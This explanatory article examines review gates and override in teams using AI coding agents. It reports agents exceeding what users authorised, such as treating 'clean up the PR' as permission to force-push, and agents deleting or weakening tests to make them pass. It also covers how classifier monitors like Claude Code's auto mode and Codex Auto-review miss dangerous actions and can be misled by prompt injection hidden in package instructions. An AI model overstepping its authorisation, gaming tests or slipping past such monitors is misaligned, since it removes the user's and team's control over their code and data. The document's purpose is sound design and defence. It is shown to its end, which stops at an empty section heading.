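# Human override and dissent in software teams that use AI coding agents

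## What it means to overrule a coding agent

In software development, human override is a person's power to refuse, replace or reverse work that an AI system has produced or approved. An override is any decision that uses this power. Override matters most in teams that use coding agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out software tasks by editing files, running commands and proposing changes. Some of these teams let agents write most of their code and let other AI programs review it. Dissent is broader than override because it includes any stated disagreement with an AI output, whether or not the person prevails. A developer who comments "this looks wrong" on a change but still accepts it has dissented without overriding anything.

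Earlier tools such as autocomplete suggest a line or a few lines while the developer types, and the developer sees each suggestion before accepting it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as a system that plans and acts on its own towards a user's goal, using tools, a definition that excludes autocomplete. An agent may read thirty files, edit six of them, install a package and run the tests before anyone looks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who once checked single suggestions now has to follow changes across files and sessions and answer requests for approval along the way.

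Claude Code's longest unwatched runs lasted more than forty minutes, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a news report on usage data from Anthropic, the agent's maker. Anthropic noted that the most extreme runs had become somewhat shorter since mid-January 2026. It also reported that the share of projects on the code-hosting service GitHub that show coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, so reviewers now have more AI-written changes to fit into their time.

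### One database fix, from request to rollback

In an invented example, an online shop's nightly invoice job fails because several thousand rows in the orders table have no currency. A developer asks a coding agent to find and fix the cause. The agent finds that the checkout code stopped recording the currency two weeks earlier. It proposes to correct that code and to write a migration (a script that changes a database's structure or contents) that will put "EUR" in every row with no currency. But the shop also sells in Switzerland, and some of those rows should read "CHF".

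A developer can reject the agent's plan before any code is written. In Claude Code's plan mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the agent reads files and writes a proposal but normally edits no source code until the developer approves. The developer can choose "No, keep planning" and then tell the agent what to change. Correcting the plan at this point takes one sentence ("take the currency from the customer's country"), and there is no code to throw away. The mistake can be hard to spot, though, because the plan may be no more specific than "fill in missing currency values".

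Suppose the developer misses it. The agent writes the migration and tries to test it, which brings up a permission prompt, a request for the user to allow one action, such as running a command. In Claude Code's Manual mode, such a prompt appears before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The important detail in this prompt is the database address, because the command may point at a test copy or at the live shop. Wu and colleagues stress that an agent's actions can have effects that never appear in the resulting code. If the developer allows the command and the address is the live one, the wrong currencies are in the orders table before there is anything to review, and the code looks the same as it would have if the developer had refused.

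A user on current default settings may never see that prompt. Claude Code's auto mode replaces permission prompts with an automated approver, a program that allows or blocks the agent's actions. Auto mode is the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. Its default rules block production migrations, so the approver should stop this command, but Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

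The developer then reviews the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old code with the new, and can correct the code by hand, discard the change or send the agent back to work. In this example, a careful reader has a fair chance of catching the problem because "EUR" is visible in the diff. In general, reading a diff is harder than it sounds. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they felt distant from code they had not written, and that they had to reread the whole change every time the agent made a correction.

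The change then goes into a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that people can discuss, approve, reject or merge into the shared code. Many teams add branch protection, repository settings that block changes to the shared code until conditions such as an approval are met. A colleague who knows about the Swiss customers can now request changes and hold up the merge. If a repository requires approvals, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that the person handling the work of Copilot, GitHub's own agent, cannot provide one for its pull request, so another reviewer must approve it. By default, automatic build and test jobs on Copilot's pull requests also wait until somebody presses a button, because those jobs can have access to secrets.

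An AI reviewer, a program that uses a language model to comment on, approve or block a pull request, may also review the migration. GitHub's version only comments by default. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let its approval count towards the required number of approvals. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (GitHub, 2026) describes this setting as off by default.

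A team can merge the code without running the migration on live orders. In many teams release is a separate step, and whoever is responsible for it can hold the script back, run it on a copy of the data and count the Swiss orders. After release, the team can overrule the agent only by rolling the change back. Reverting the code takes minutes, but it does not restore the data. Once every empty row reads "EUR", nobody can tell from the table which rows used to be empty. To restore them, the team needs a list of the changed rows or a backup stored where the agent cannot damage it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) discusses a database incident in which the primary data and the recovery data were exposed to the same failure.

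Each of these points is a review gate only if work is meant to stop there until a person or program decides whether it may continue. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the action, from an effective gate, which ties the decision to a point of enforcement. If the shop's repository requires no approval and the colleague only comments "don't merge, Swiss orders", the colleague has dissented, but the developer can still merge the migration.

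### Rejecting, overruling and bypassing

People use "override" for acts that have little in common. A developer who requests changes to a migration written by a colleague's agent is rejecting the agent's output, and the developer's judgment stands. If that judgment is mistaken, the usual result is lost time, because the agent redoes the work or the two developers talk it over and merge the migration after all.

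Overruling an AI reviewer or an automated approver is different because a program has already blocked or flagged the work and a person decides that it may proceed. Suppose the agent has corrected the migration, the team has tested it on a copy, and the developer tells the agent to run it on the live database, but auto mode blocks the command. The developer can approve the command in Claude Code's list of blocked actions so that the agent may retry. The developer can also approve it in the conversation, but must name the action and the particular thing that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" (a command that overwrites the shared history of the code) is not enough, because it does not name the branch. Such an approval normally covers one action. For some blocks, no message is enough, and the developer must leave auto mode and answer an ordinary permission prompt.

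Overruling an AI reviewer can take very little effort. If Copilot's review criticises the migration and the developer disagrees, the developer can close the comment as "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" from a menu that GitHub (2026) introduced in August. (The third option, "Addressed", records agreement.) Wrongly dismissing a comment tends to do more harm than wrongly rejecting a change, because it lets a fault through. A person can also overrule an AI reviewer's approval by refusing to merge the change, and the risk is then only delay.

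Bypass means getting work past a review gate without the decision that the gate requires. The developer could start Claude Code in the mode that disables permission prompts and safety checks, or an administrator could push the migration straight to the protected branch. The administrator may be right about the migration, but the reviewer the team wanted to hear from has not looked at it. Rejecting and overruling are both ways for people to exercise authority over the software, whereas a bypass skips the decision in which they would have exercised it.

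A bypass may or may not leave a trace. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) distinguishes a "break glass" bypass, which takes an explicit action and generates prominent audit signals, from an exemption, which silently skips the rules and is intended for trusted, high-volume automation. GitHub's *Info messages for bypassing branch protections in Git* (2023) reports that pushes that bypassed branch rules had historically produced no indication of it, so even the person pushing the code might not have noticed.

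Two kinds of approval are close to the line between satisfying the gate and bypassing it. A silent approval, one with no written comment, looks the same in the record whether the reviewer read carefully for an hour or glanced at the title. It is not a bypass, because the reviewer did decide, even if the decision was worthless. A merge approved only by an AI reviewer satisfies the gate if administrators have let that approval count, but it is a bypass if the repository requires human approval. People disagree about whether a team should let software satisfy the gate, and the definition does not settle that dispute.

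### Fast, auditable and not routinely skipped

A useful override has to be fast, because reviewers will stop fewer bad changes if each one takes half an hour to stop. It has to be auditable, so that somebody can later find out who decided what and why. It also has to be part of a process that people do not routinely skip. Most design choices that improve one of these properties make another worse.

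GitHub requires a written reason from anyone who dismisses a colleague's blocking review. *Dismissing reviews on Pull Requests*, which introduced the feature, explains that a reviewer who requests changes and then goes on vacation can block a pull request for days. GitHub made collaborators state why they were dismissing a review to keep them from getting around the review requirement "out of convenience". The current instructions, *Dismissing a pull request review*, still require the comment and place it in the pull request's conversation. This is a sensible requirement for letting blocked work through, but requiring a written reason to stop an agent's work can encourage approval. If rejecting the migration takes a paragraph and approving it takes one click, a tired reviewer with twenty agent changes in the queue has a reason to approve. A menu such as GitHub's resolution reasons reduces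 the effort to a click or two, but selecting "Incorrect" does not explain what was wrong with the change.

The fuller alternative is a disagreement log, which records what the AI proposed, what the person decided instead, who decided, when and why. For the shop, an entry might say that the agent proposed "EUR" for all empty rows and that the reviewer required the currency of the customer's country because of Swiss orders, with the reviewer's name and the date. Few teams seem close to this. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and only 41 reported logging or auditing agent actions. A log of actions would still lack the person's decision and the reasons for it.

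An emergency path lets engineers skip the gate in urgent cases, and teams normally record each bypass and check it afterwards. If the migration locks the orders table at two in the morning and the shop cannot sell, the engineer on call should not have to wait for a second reviewer to wake up. But engineers can also use the path on a Friday afternoon to finish before the weekend, when nothing is urgent. Hospitals have the same problem with emergency access to patient records. HL7, a health-data standards body, has a draft model for record systems under which the system logs the who, what, when, where and why of such access. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, by Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, starts from the observation that users of health records frequently circumvent security rules to get through their daily work.

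Adding more gates does not solve this, because frequent questions tempt people to skip them. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes asking about every file write and command as a safe default, but one that prevents users from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic acknowledges that some developers respond by switching the permission checks off. It was introducing a replacement for the prompts, so it had a reason to emphasize their drawbacks. The interview study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) provides some independent support, as one practitioner described paying less attention as the requests became familiar.

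Those who want a person to approve every change give the most weight to the missed Swiss orders, because a program without knowledge of the business could easily have passed that change. Those who would let software approve routine changes answer that the colleague is more likely to notice the currency if they haven't already clicked through thirty harmless changes that day. The disagreement is partly about facts, some of which a team can measure. The override rate is the share of AI outputs or actions that people reject or change at a gate. A low rate is ambiguous, because it could mean that the agent makes few mistakes or that the reviewer has stopped reading. The catch rate is the share of bad outputs or actions that a reviewer stops. It is more informative but harder to obtain, because somebody has to know which outputs were bad. One way to know is to plant harmless errors, called seeded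 faults. For example, a team could submit a migration with the wrong currency, pointed at a test database, and see whether anyone sends it back.

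## How review gates let a person reject agent output

Somebody could reject the shop's currency migration at eight points, from the agent's first plan to the live orders table. At most of these points, work pauses until someone makes a decision. Feature flags and rollback come after release, when the team can only undo a change.

### From plan to rollback

Plan approval is the first review gate. A developer who approves a plan in Claude Code also chooses how much of the later work to review. One option lets the agent continue in auto mode, and another has the developer check each edit. To correct the plan before the agent starts, the developer can press Ctrl+G and edit it in a text editor. Shift+Tab normally switches between permission modes, but Anthropic warns that pressing it at the approval prompt approves the plan.

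Coding agents differ in when they ask for permission. Claude Code's Manual mode asks before most actions that change something. OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and networks it can reach. According to OpenAI, Codex's "on-request" policy makes it ask only when it needs to go beyond those limits. In either product, the user can refuse by answering no, which takes seconds. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the prompt for a shell command can also offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so a developer who is tired of prompts can end most of them while approving a single command.

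After the agent edits files, the developer accepts or rejects the diff. Claude Code's acceptEdits mode lets the agent change project files without asking, and Anthropic recommends it to people who prefer to review changes afterwards. To reject changes in this mode, the developer has to undo edits already on disk. The usual Git commands for this discard all uncommitted changes, including the developer's own, so Claude Code's auto mode blocks the agent from running several of them by default.

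If a reviewer requests changes on a pull request that needs approval, it cannot be merged until that reviewer approves it or somebody dismisses the review. A minimum-approval rule sets how many people must approve. A code-owner rule requires some of those approvals to come from the people or teams listed in a repository file as owners of the changed paths. The shop could make the colleague who knows about the Swiss customers the owner of the migrations folder, and GitHub would then request that colleague's review whenever an agent changed anything in it.

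Code-owner rules suit agents particularly well because agents often change more than the developer asked for. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists lockfiles, build configurations and unrelated tests among the files agents routinely touch. Reviewers who focus on the requested change miss these edits. OWASP calls this the most common review failure in agentic coding, though it gives no figures. It advises teams to require specific reviewers for build configurations, deployment scripts and the files that hold an agent's standing instructions. A related GitHub setting cancels existing approvals when somebody pushes new commits. Without it, an agent can add code after a colleague has approved the change, and the approval still counts.

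Release approval applies to merged code. GitHub can hold a deployment job until one of the listed reviewers approves it, and a rejection ends the job. A feature flag is a switch in the running software that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release. If the corrected checkout code misbehaves and is behind a flag, the team can turn it off in seconds. Turning it off doesn't restore rows that the migration has already changed, so the team needs a rollback and a backup for those.

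The times in this table are rough estimates for a change the size of the shop's migration. None of the vendors publishes measurements.

| Gate | Time to reject | Already happened | Record left | Who may bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Minutes, mostly reading | Agent has read files and perhaps run exploratory commands | Plan and reply in the session history | The user |
| Permission prompt | Seconds | Earlier permitted actions have run | Session history on the user's machine | The user, unless administrators forbid it |
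| Diff | Minutes | Files have changed locally; commands have had their effects | Often none, if the developer discards the edits | The user |
| Requested changes | Minutes to an hour | Code is on a branch; automatic tests may have run | Reviewer, time and written comment | People who may dismiss reviews; actors on the bypass list |
| Code-owner and minimum approvals | No time, since withholding approval is enough | Same as for requested changes | Approvals, but no reason for a missing one | Actors on the bypass list |
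| Release approval | Minutes | Code is in the shared branch | Approver, decision and optional comment | Administrators, unless the team disables this |
| Feature flag | Seconds | Customers may have used the feature | Depends on the flag system | Whoever can edit flags |
| Rollback | Minutes for code, hours or longer for data | Everything, including damage to data | Revert or deployment record | Not applicable |

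Developers can reject agent output quickly at an approval prompt or when viewing a diff, but this leaves little record, and only on their own machines. Pull request review is slower but leaves a record the whole team can read. A team that wants to learn from its rejections will therefore find most of its evidence in pull requests and miss much of what developers rejected earlier.

### Effort, silence and self-approval

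At several gates, refusing takes more work than agreeing. GitHub requires a comment with a request for changes but not with an approval. In Claude Code's plan prompt, both kinds of approval take one selection, while "No, keep planning" leaves the developer to explain what should change. Some of this extra work is unavoidable, since an agent can do little with a bare "no". A team can still reduce it by accepting a one-sentence explanation, or by letting the agent draft the explanation for the reviewer to correct.

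Reviewers can also lose time because the request contains too little information. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, lists four things each request should include: a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of what the agent has done. For the shop's migration, the impact assessment would be the useful part, provided it broke down the affected rows by country.

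Gates also differ in what they do when nobody answers. A pull request with no reviewer waits, which is safe but encourages people to look for a way around it. GitHub automatically fails a deployment job if nobody approves it within 30 days. In Claude Code's auto mode, if the agent tries to delete a critical directory, such as the user's home directory, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. Any keypress stops the countdown. If it runs out, Claude Code denies the command and the agent carries on with something else. After three unanswered prompts in a session, Claude Code denies further such deletions immediately until the user sends a new message.

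AWS recommends a version of the same rule for whole organisations in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. Under it, an unanswered request goes to a second reviewer or to management, or else ends in a safe fallback, which normally means blocking the operation. AWS also advises teams to monitor the length of the approval queue. A growing queue is a sign that reviewers cannot keep up, and teams can see it before anyone starts approving requests without reading them.

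A reviewer who is present but unsure can use the same escalation route. The shop's reviewer could request changes to stop the merge, state the doubt ("are all of these customers in the euro area?") and ask the code owner to decide.

Who may approve an agent's work depends on whose account the agent uses. If a local agent commits under the developer's name, the developer is the author of the pull request, and GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests. If the agent has its own account, the developer who gave it the task can look like an independent reviewer. GitHub closes this gap for Copilot, as the previous section described. A team that connects another agent through a separate account should check whether its rules do the same.

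By default, Claude Code's auto mode blocks the agent from approving its own pull request and from merging one that no human has approved. OWASP requires a named human owner for every AI-generated change, but it does not require a different person to approve the change. AWS says the end user of an application can also be the approver in interactive use, but workflows with separate reviewer roles need a mechanism that sends the request to somebody else. For the shop's migration, a second reviewer is worth the delay because the developer who missed the Swiss orders when reading the plan is likely to miss them again.

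### The Apache veto

The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts volunteer-run projects such as the Apache web server, has a rule for dissent that is much older than AI coding agents. Anyone with a binding vote can veto a code change by voting −1. The veto is valid only if the voter gives a technical justification, for example that the change opens a security hole or slows the software down. Nobody can outvote a valid veto, so supporters of the change must alter the code or persuade the objector to withdraw the veto.

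When someone challenges a veto, the bylaws of Apache Hadoop, one of the foundation's projects, let anyone with a binding vote confirm that it is valid, even if they disagree with it. The colleague's "don't merge, Swiss orders" would be valid because it names something the migration gets wrong, while "I don't trust AI code" would not. The rule protects a lone dissenter who has a reason and stops people from blocking work because of taste or rank.

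Apache limits the veto in two ways that teams with coding agents could copy. A veto can't block a release, which needs at least three positive binding votes and more positive than negative ones. And for many routine matters, Apache projects use "lazy consensus", in which somebody announces a plan, usually waits 72 hours, and goes ahead if nobody objects. This treats silence as consent, the opposite of what AWS recommends for high-risk agent actions. That is reasonable when volunteers discuss a few proposals a week and can revert a mistake, but it would be a poor rule for a production migration or for a reviewer who receives twenty agent changes a day.

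A team would also have to decide whether an AI reviewer may cast a veto. Requiring a technical reason for a veto filters objections because people find it awkward to invent a reason. A language model can produce a plausible one for almost any objection, so the requirement would filter out very little. The rule would keep more of its purpose if only people could cast binding votes and the AI reviewer supplied arguments that they could adopt.

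### Emergency paths

A team that lets people bypass a review gate in an emergency should decide who may do so, how long the exception lasts, what reason the person must give and who reviews the bypass afterwards. GitHub's settings cover several of these, and the team has to add the rest.

GitHub's rulesets, which include its newer form of branch protection, each have a bypass list of roles, teams or apps that may skip the rules. GitHub's *Repository rules public beta updates* (2023) announced an option to limit a bypass to pull requests. The engineer on call can then merge an urgent fix without the missing approval, but cannot push it straight to the protected branch. This adds perhaps a minute and leaves a pull request that colleagues can review the next morning. For most teams, it is a better way to handle emergencies than unrestricted pushing.

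People who are not on the bypass list can request an exception. GitHub's *Push rule delegated bypass and custom property regex support are generally available* (2025) describes this process for push rules, which can block files by path, type or size. Developers submit requests within GitHub, somebody reviews every request, and the developer gets the answer by email. According to GitHub's *About rulesets*, the people on the bypass list oversee requests to get past push protection, which blocks commits containing secrets such as passwords. If they refuse a request, the contributor must remove the blocked content from the commits before pushing again. Requests expire after seven days, and people with bypass privileges must give a reason when they push a secret.

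In the same 2025 announcement, GitHub offered a preview of bypass requests for repository policies, covering actions such as deleting a repository or making a private one public. Requests suit these actions because they are rarely urgent and can be hard to undo. An engineer on call at night cannot wait for an answer, so they need standing permission to bypass, with review afterwards.

The seven-day limit applies to requests, not to standing permission. A place on the bypass list lasts until somebody edits the list, so an engineer added for one incident can still be there a year later. An administrator can also switch the rules off for everyone. GitHub's *Managing policies for code governance* lists temporarily disabling a ruleset among the ordinary edits, and nothing in that option forces anyone to turn it back on. Anyone with read access to a repository can view its active rulesets, according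 to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization*. This is a modest safeguard, since a developer can notice that a ruleset is missing.

AWS discusses the same problem using the term "persistent trust grants", which let a reviewer approve a pattern of operations once so that later matching operations can run without further approval. It recommends tying each grant to a specific command, parameter shape or resource, and letting reviewers revoke it. Higher-risk operations should either require fresh confirmation at set intervals or be ineligible for these grants. AWS advises against wildcard grants because they remove human oversight from a whole class of operations.

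Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode meets few of these conditions. A user must enable it when starting the session and accept a warning, which appears only the first time. The user gives no reason, and nothing prompts a colleague to look at the session afterwards. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated environments such as containers, and administrators can forbid it. Rules that deny a command still apply in this mode, and the agent still has to ask before deleting critical directories. In later versions, users can set a variable whose name includes the words "even more dangerously" to remove that prompt.

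### Three policies on who reviews

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes a heated argument over how much reviewing people should still do. Some see human review as the bottleneck that keeps companies from the productivity AI promised, while others want people to stay accountable and involved at every step. A middle position has become the default in at least one widely used product.

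The first policy is that a person reviews every change. OWASP tells teams not to deploy AI-generated code until a human has reviewed and approved it, and not to treat an AI reviewer's approval as a substitute. Its reason is that the developer who commits the code is responsible for it, since the tool is not. Approval is supposed to mean that the developer has read and understood the change. Newman and colleagues report that Debian, the volunteer project behind one of the main Linux distributions, also requires human review of all pull requests, and that the two sets of guidelines cite security and the need for human responsibility.

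This policy covers code about to enter the shared branch. It does not require a person to approve every command an agent runs before then. For that earlier stage, OWASP mainly advises confining the agent with sandboxes, restricted commands and short-lived credentials. A team can therefore follow the policy and still let software answer most permission prompts. But the team then needs branch protection on the server, because Claude Code's auto mode now lets the agent push to any ordinary branch of the repository it works in, including the default one. Without that protection, agent code could reach the shared branch without a pull request for a person to review.

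Under the second policy, people decide only the risky cases. AWS argues that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamp approvals, while sending none puts no limit on the agent's autonomy. Its two pages of guidance differ slightly on which actions need approval. Under one, read-only operations proceed, but even low-risk writes need a single reviewer. The other has an intermediate "notify" tier, in which medium-risk actions proceed while an operator is told about them. The shop's migration would need approval under either because it is hard to reverse.

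AWS says that risk classification must not rely on a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the request, because an attacker could plant text that makes a dangerous action look harmless. AWS wants fixed logic, such as a policy engine, to make the final decision, and accepts a language model only as an extra input that the fixed logic checks. Auto mode and Auto-review, the corresponding feature in Codex, do what AWS warns against to varying degrees, since they use a language model to sort the cases that fixed rules leave open.

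Under the third policy, nobody reviews code. StrongDM, a company that sells software for controlling access to computer systems, instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans", as Newman and colleagues quote it. People there write specifications and scenarios, which describe what a user should be able to do with the software, and agents write code until it satisfies them. StrongDM keeps scenarios outside the codebase so that the coding agents cannot write code just to fit the tests. A person who dislikes the result changes the specification or adds a scenario, and the agents try again.

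OWASP's strongest argument against this approach is that agents sometimes make tests pass by deleting or weakening them, or by asserting the faulty behaviour. Using scenarios that the coding agent cannot access addresses part of that, but it does not solve the shop's problem. If nobody has written a scenario with a Swiss customer, the migration passes every test and the wrong currencies go live. Supporters can reply that a human reviewer who had forgotten Switzerland would also have approved the diff, and that a scenario, once written, checks every later change with almost no extra effort. The policies would then differ mostly in whether somebody has to remember Switzerland at every review or only once, when writing the scenario.

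### How auto mode and Auto-review decide

Claude Code's auto mode began as an opt-in research preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Version 2.1.283 made auto mode the default for every plan and provider. An October update to the announcement extended the change to most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode. Scripted runs also start in Manual mode, and Claude Code denies any action in them that needs approval unless a rule or another program permits it.

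Codex still sends its approval requests to the user by default. OpenAI's *权限* (the Chinese version of its guide to permissions) recommends asking for approval as the starting point for most tasks, and users of the desktop app must enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it. But Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that version 0.149.0, released in August, retired Codex's most cautious policy, which prompted for every command that changed anything, even inside the sandbox.

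In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, deny it or force a prompt. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project, with some exceptions for sensitive files. Most of what remains, including many shell commands and network requests, goes to a classifier, which is a second language model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage examines the same material and reasons step by step before deciding.

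The second stage spares users many false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its user's authorisation, adding the second stage raised the share of actions allowed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for the two stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. These tests also predate changes to the classifier and to the model it runs on.

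In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had authorised. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push. Under the rules, the classifier is supposed to interpret requests more narrowly. A request to clean up old branches does not authorise the agent to delete branches on the server, because the user may have meant only the local copies.

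Anthropic deliberately limits what the classifier receives. When Claude Code sends the classifier request itself, it includes the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, apart from simple lookups. It leaves out the agent's explanations, so they cannot sway the classifier's decision, and the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, so instructions planted there don't reach the classifier. These limits partly answer AWS's objection, but they sometimes leave the classifier without a fact it needs, such as whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. For many sessions, Anthropic's server now does the checking as part of the ordinary model request, and Anthropic does not state that the same limits apply there.

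When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and normally looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. Users cannot change either threshold. In a scripted run with nobody to ask, the blocked action does not run and the agent keeps working. Anthropic's original design ended such runs.

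Anthropic divides the rules for auto mode's classifier into hard and soft denials. Most of the built-in rules are soft, including those against production migrations and force-pushes, and a clear instruction from the user or an exception in the settings can override them. The built-in hard denial covers data exfiltration, which means sending code, secrets or other sensitive data to places the organisation doesn't trust. The classifier should never approve that, whatever the user says.

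Some actions never depend on the classifier's approval. When Claude Code recognises an attempt to delete a critical directory, by default it either asks the user or denies the deletion. Certain connected tools always require a person's answer. An organisation can also write rules that deny a command outright or force a prompt for it. Anthropic points out that these rules are firmer than the organisation's soft denials, which a developer's personal exception can override. A custom list of hard denials replaces the built-in list unless it explicitly includes the defaults, so a company that adds one prohibition can accidentally remove the built-in one against exfiltration.

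Auto-review has a narrower job because the sandbox already determines whether most actions are allowed. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate agent rules only on requests to cross the sandbox boundary that would otherwise have gone to a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 720 reached the reviewer, which refused seven. Three of those refusals ended with a question to the user.

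Codex's reviewing agent receives more information than Claude Code's classifier. It gets the visible conversation, including tool results, and can look up missing facts. This may help it understand the situation better, but it also exposes the reviewer to any hostile text in those results. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, Codex stops the agent's current turn. A user who disagrees with a refusal can select that action and approve one retry. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which treats the approval as context and can refuse again, overriding the user's decision, if its policy does not let users overrule that kind of denial.

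### A check that usually works

A language model that judges an agent's actions will sometimes be wrong, and nobody can predict when. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but notes that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers. He is more worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. For example, a software package's instructions might tell the agent to download model files with a malicious helper program before running the tests. The command would look like ordinary setup, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it.

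Neither company claims a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review is not deterministic but can weigh intent and circumstances that a fixed rule would ignore. In tests, attackers misled it into approving commands that the user had not approved. They defend Auto-review by arguing, as Anthropic does, that people find ways to avoid prompts. Some switch off the sandbox, and others allow every command that begins with "python".

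Anthropic similarly argues that auto mode's classifier, which misses 17% of overreaching actions, is a large improvement for somebody who runs Claude Code with all permission checks off. It concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for somebody who reads every prompt carefully. It says that auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and it repeated that advice for production changes when it made the mode the default. The argument is persuasive for routine work but weaker as a defence of the default, which also applies to careful users, who may not know that they have given up some of their own review.

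Anthropic's strongest evidence on prompt injection comes from a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This result calls for some caution because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models even with no permission checks. The models themselves resisted nearly all of these attacks, so the test can show very little about what the classifier adds. Willison asks for more independent confirmation.

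Fixed rules also have gaps. A team can require a prompt for every command that begins with "git push", but Anthropic warns that the same command with an option before "push" does not match the rule and runs without a prompt. A fixed rule reliably stops only the commands it describes. The classifier can recognise a rewritten command, though not every time. It is better to use both, but Willison's malicious package might get past either one. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. In the shop, an agent that holds credentials only for the test database cannot put the wrong currency into live orders, even if the classifier allows the command.

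## Why people skip slow overrides: theory and older systems

Each gate in the shop requires somebody to spend time now to avoid a loss that will probably never happen. Whether this is worthwhile depends on who bears the loss, so the developer and the shop can reach different conclusions about the same gate.

### What a careful look is worth

Let p be the chance that a change is bad, h the chance that a careful look catches a bad one, L the loss avoided by catching it, and c the cost of looking. A careful look pays when

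p × h × L > c

Suppose one agent change in 500 is bad, a careful look catches 80% of the bad ones, and a missed one takes the developer 120 minutes to repair. The expected saving is 1/500 × 0.8 × 120, or about 0.19 minutes, so the developer gains from looking only if it takes less than about 12 seconds. The shop loses much more than the developer does, because it has to refund Swiss customers and correct its accounts. If that adds up to 5,000 minutes of work, the same look saves the shop an expected 8 minutes.

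A five-minute look is worthwhile for the developer only if at least one change in 19 is bad, but it is worthwhile for the shop if at least one in 800 is. Between those two rates, the shop benefits from an inspection that the developer has a private reason to skip. Better agents don't close the gap. If only one change in 5,000 is bad, looking is worth 48 seconds to the shop and about one second to the developer.

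The figures are invented, and the model is simplified. It assumes that people know p and care only about lost minutes. Most developers also care about their customers and their reputation, which raises L, but a long run of good changes may lead them to underestimate p. The model also treats a look as all or nothing, while a reviewer decides whether one more minute of reading is worth it.

A company can narrow the gap by making whoever approves a change repair any damage it causes, but this also gives people a reason to keep quiet about faults they missed. Reducing c for the individual is usually better. If the company sets aside time for review and doesn't judge developers only by how much they ship, a careful review burdens the developer very little.

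### The queue and the bypass

A change may also have to wait before anybody looks at it. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to decision is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With a capacity of 10 reviews a day and 4.5 arrivals, the average is 0.18 days, or 87 minutes of an eight-hour day, including 48 minutes for the review itself. If arrivals double to 9 a day, the average rises to a full day, and the wait before the review starts grows from 39 minutes to more than seven hours. Companies have recorded a doubling of reviewer load, so this case is realistic. At 9.5 arrivals the average is two days, and at 10 it keeps growing.

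The formula assumes that one reviewer takes changes in order, changes arrive at random, review times vary widely around their average, the load stays stable long enough, and nobody gives up. Waits would be longer if agents submitted changes in batches, and shorter if several reviewers shared one queue. Reviewers can also work faster when the queue is long, but if they do it by reading less, h falls. The exact figures would differ in a real team, but delay would still rise steeply as the load approached capacity.

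A developer is better off bypassing a review when waiting for it loses them more than skipping it would. A developer who skips it bears a share of any loss the review would have prevented and may have to explain the bypass later. Suppose each hour of waiting takes one minute of the developer's time, spent remembering what the change was about. Suppose also that colleagues question one bypass in ten and that the conversation takes half an hour, an average of three minutes per bypass. The developer's share of the loss adds the equivalent of 0.2 minutes, for a total of 3.2. At 4.5 arrivals a day, the wait takes about 1.5 minutes of the developer's time, so the developer waits. At 9 arrivals a day, under the same rules, it takes 8 minutes, so the developer bypasses the review. To prevent this by follow-up alone, colleagues would have to question more than a quarter of all bypasses.

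### Rare faults and changing thresholds

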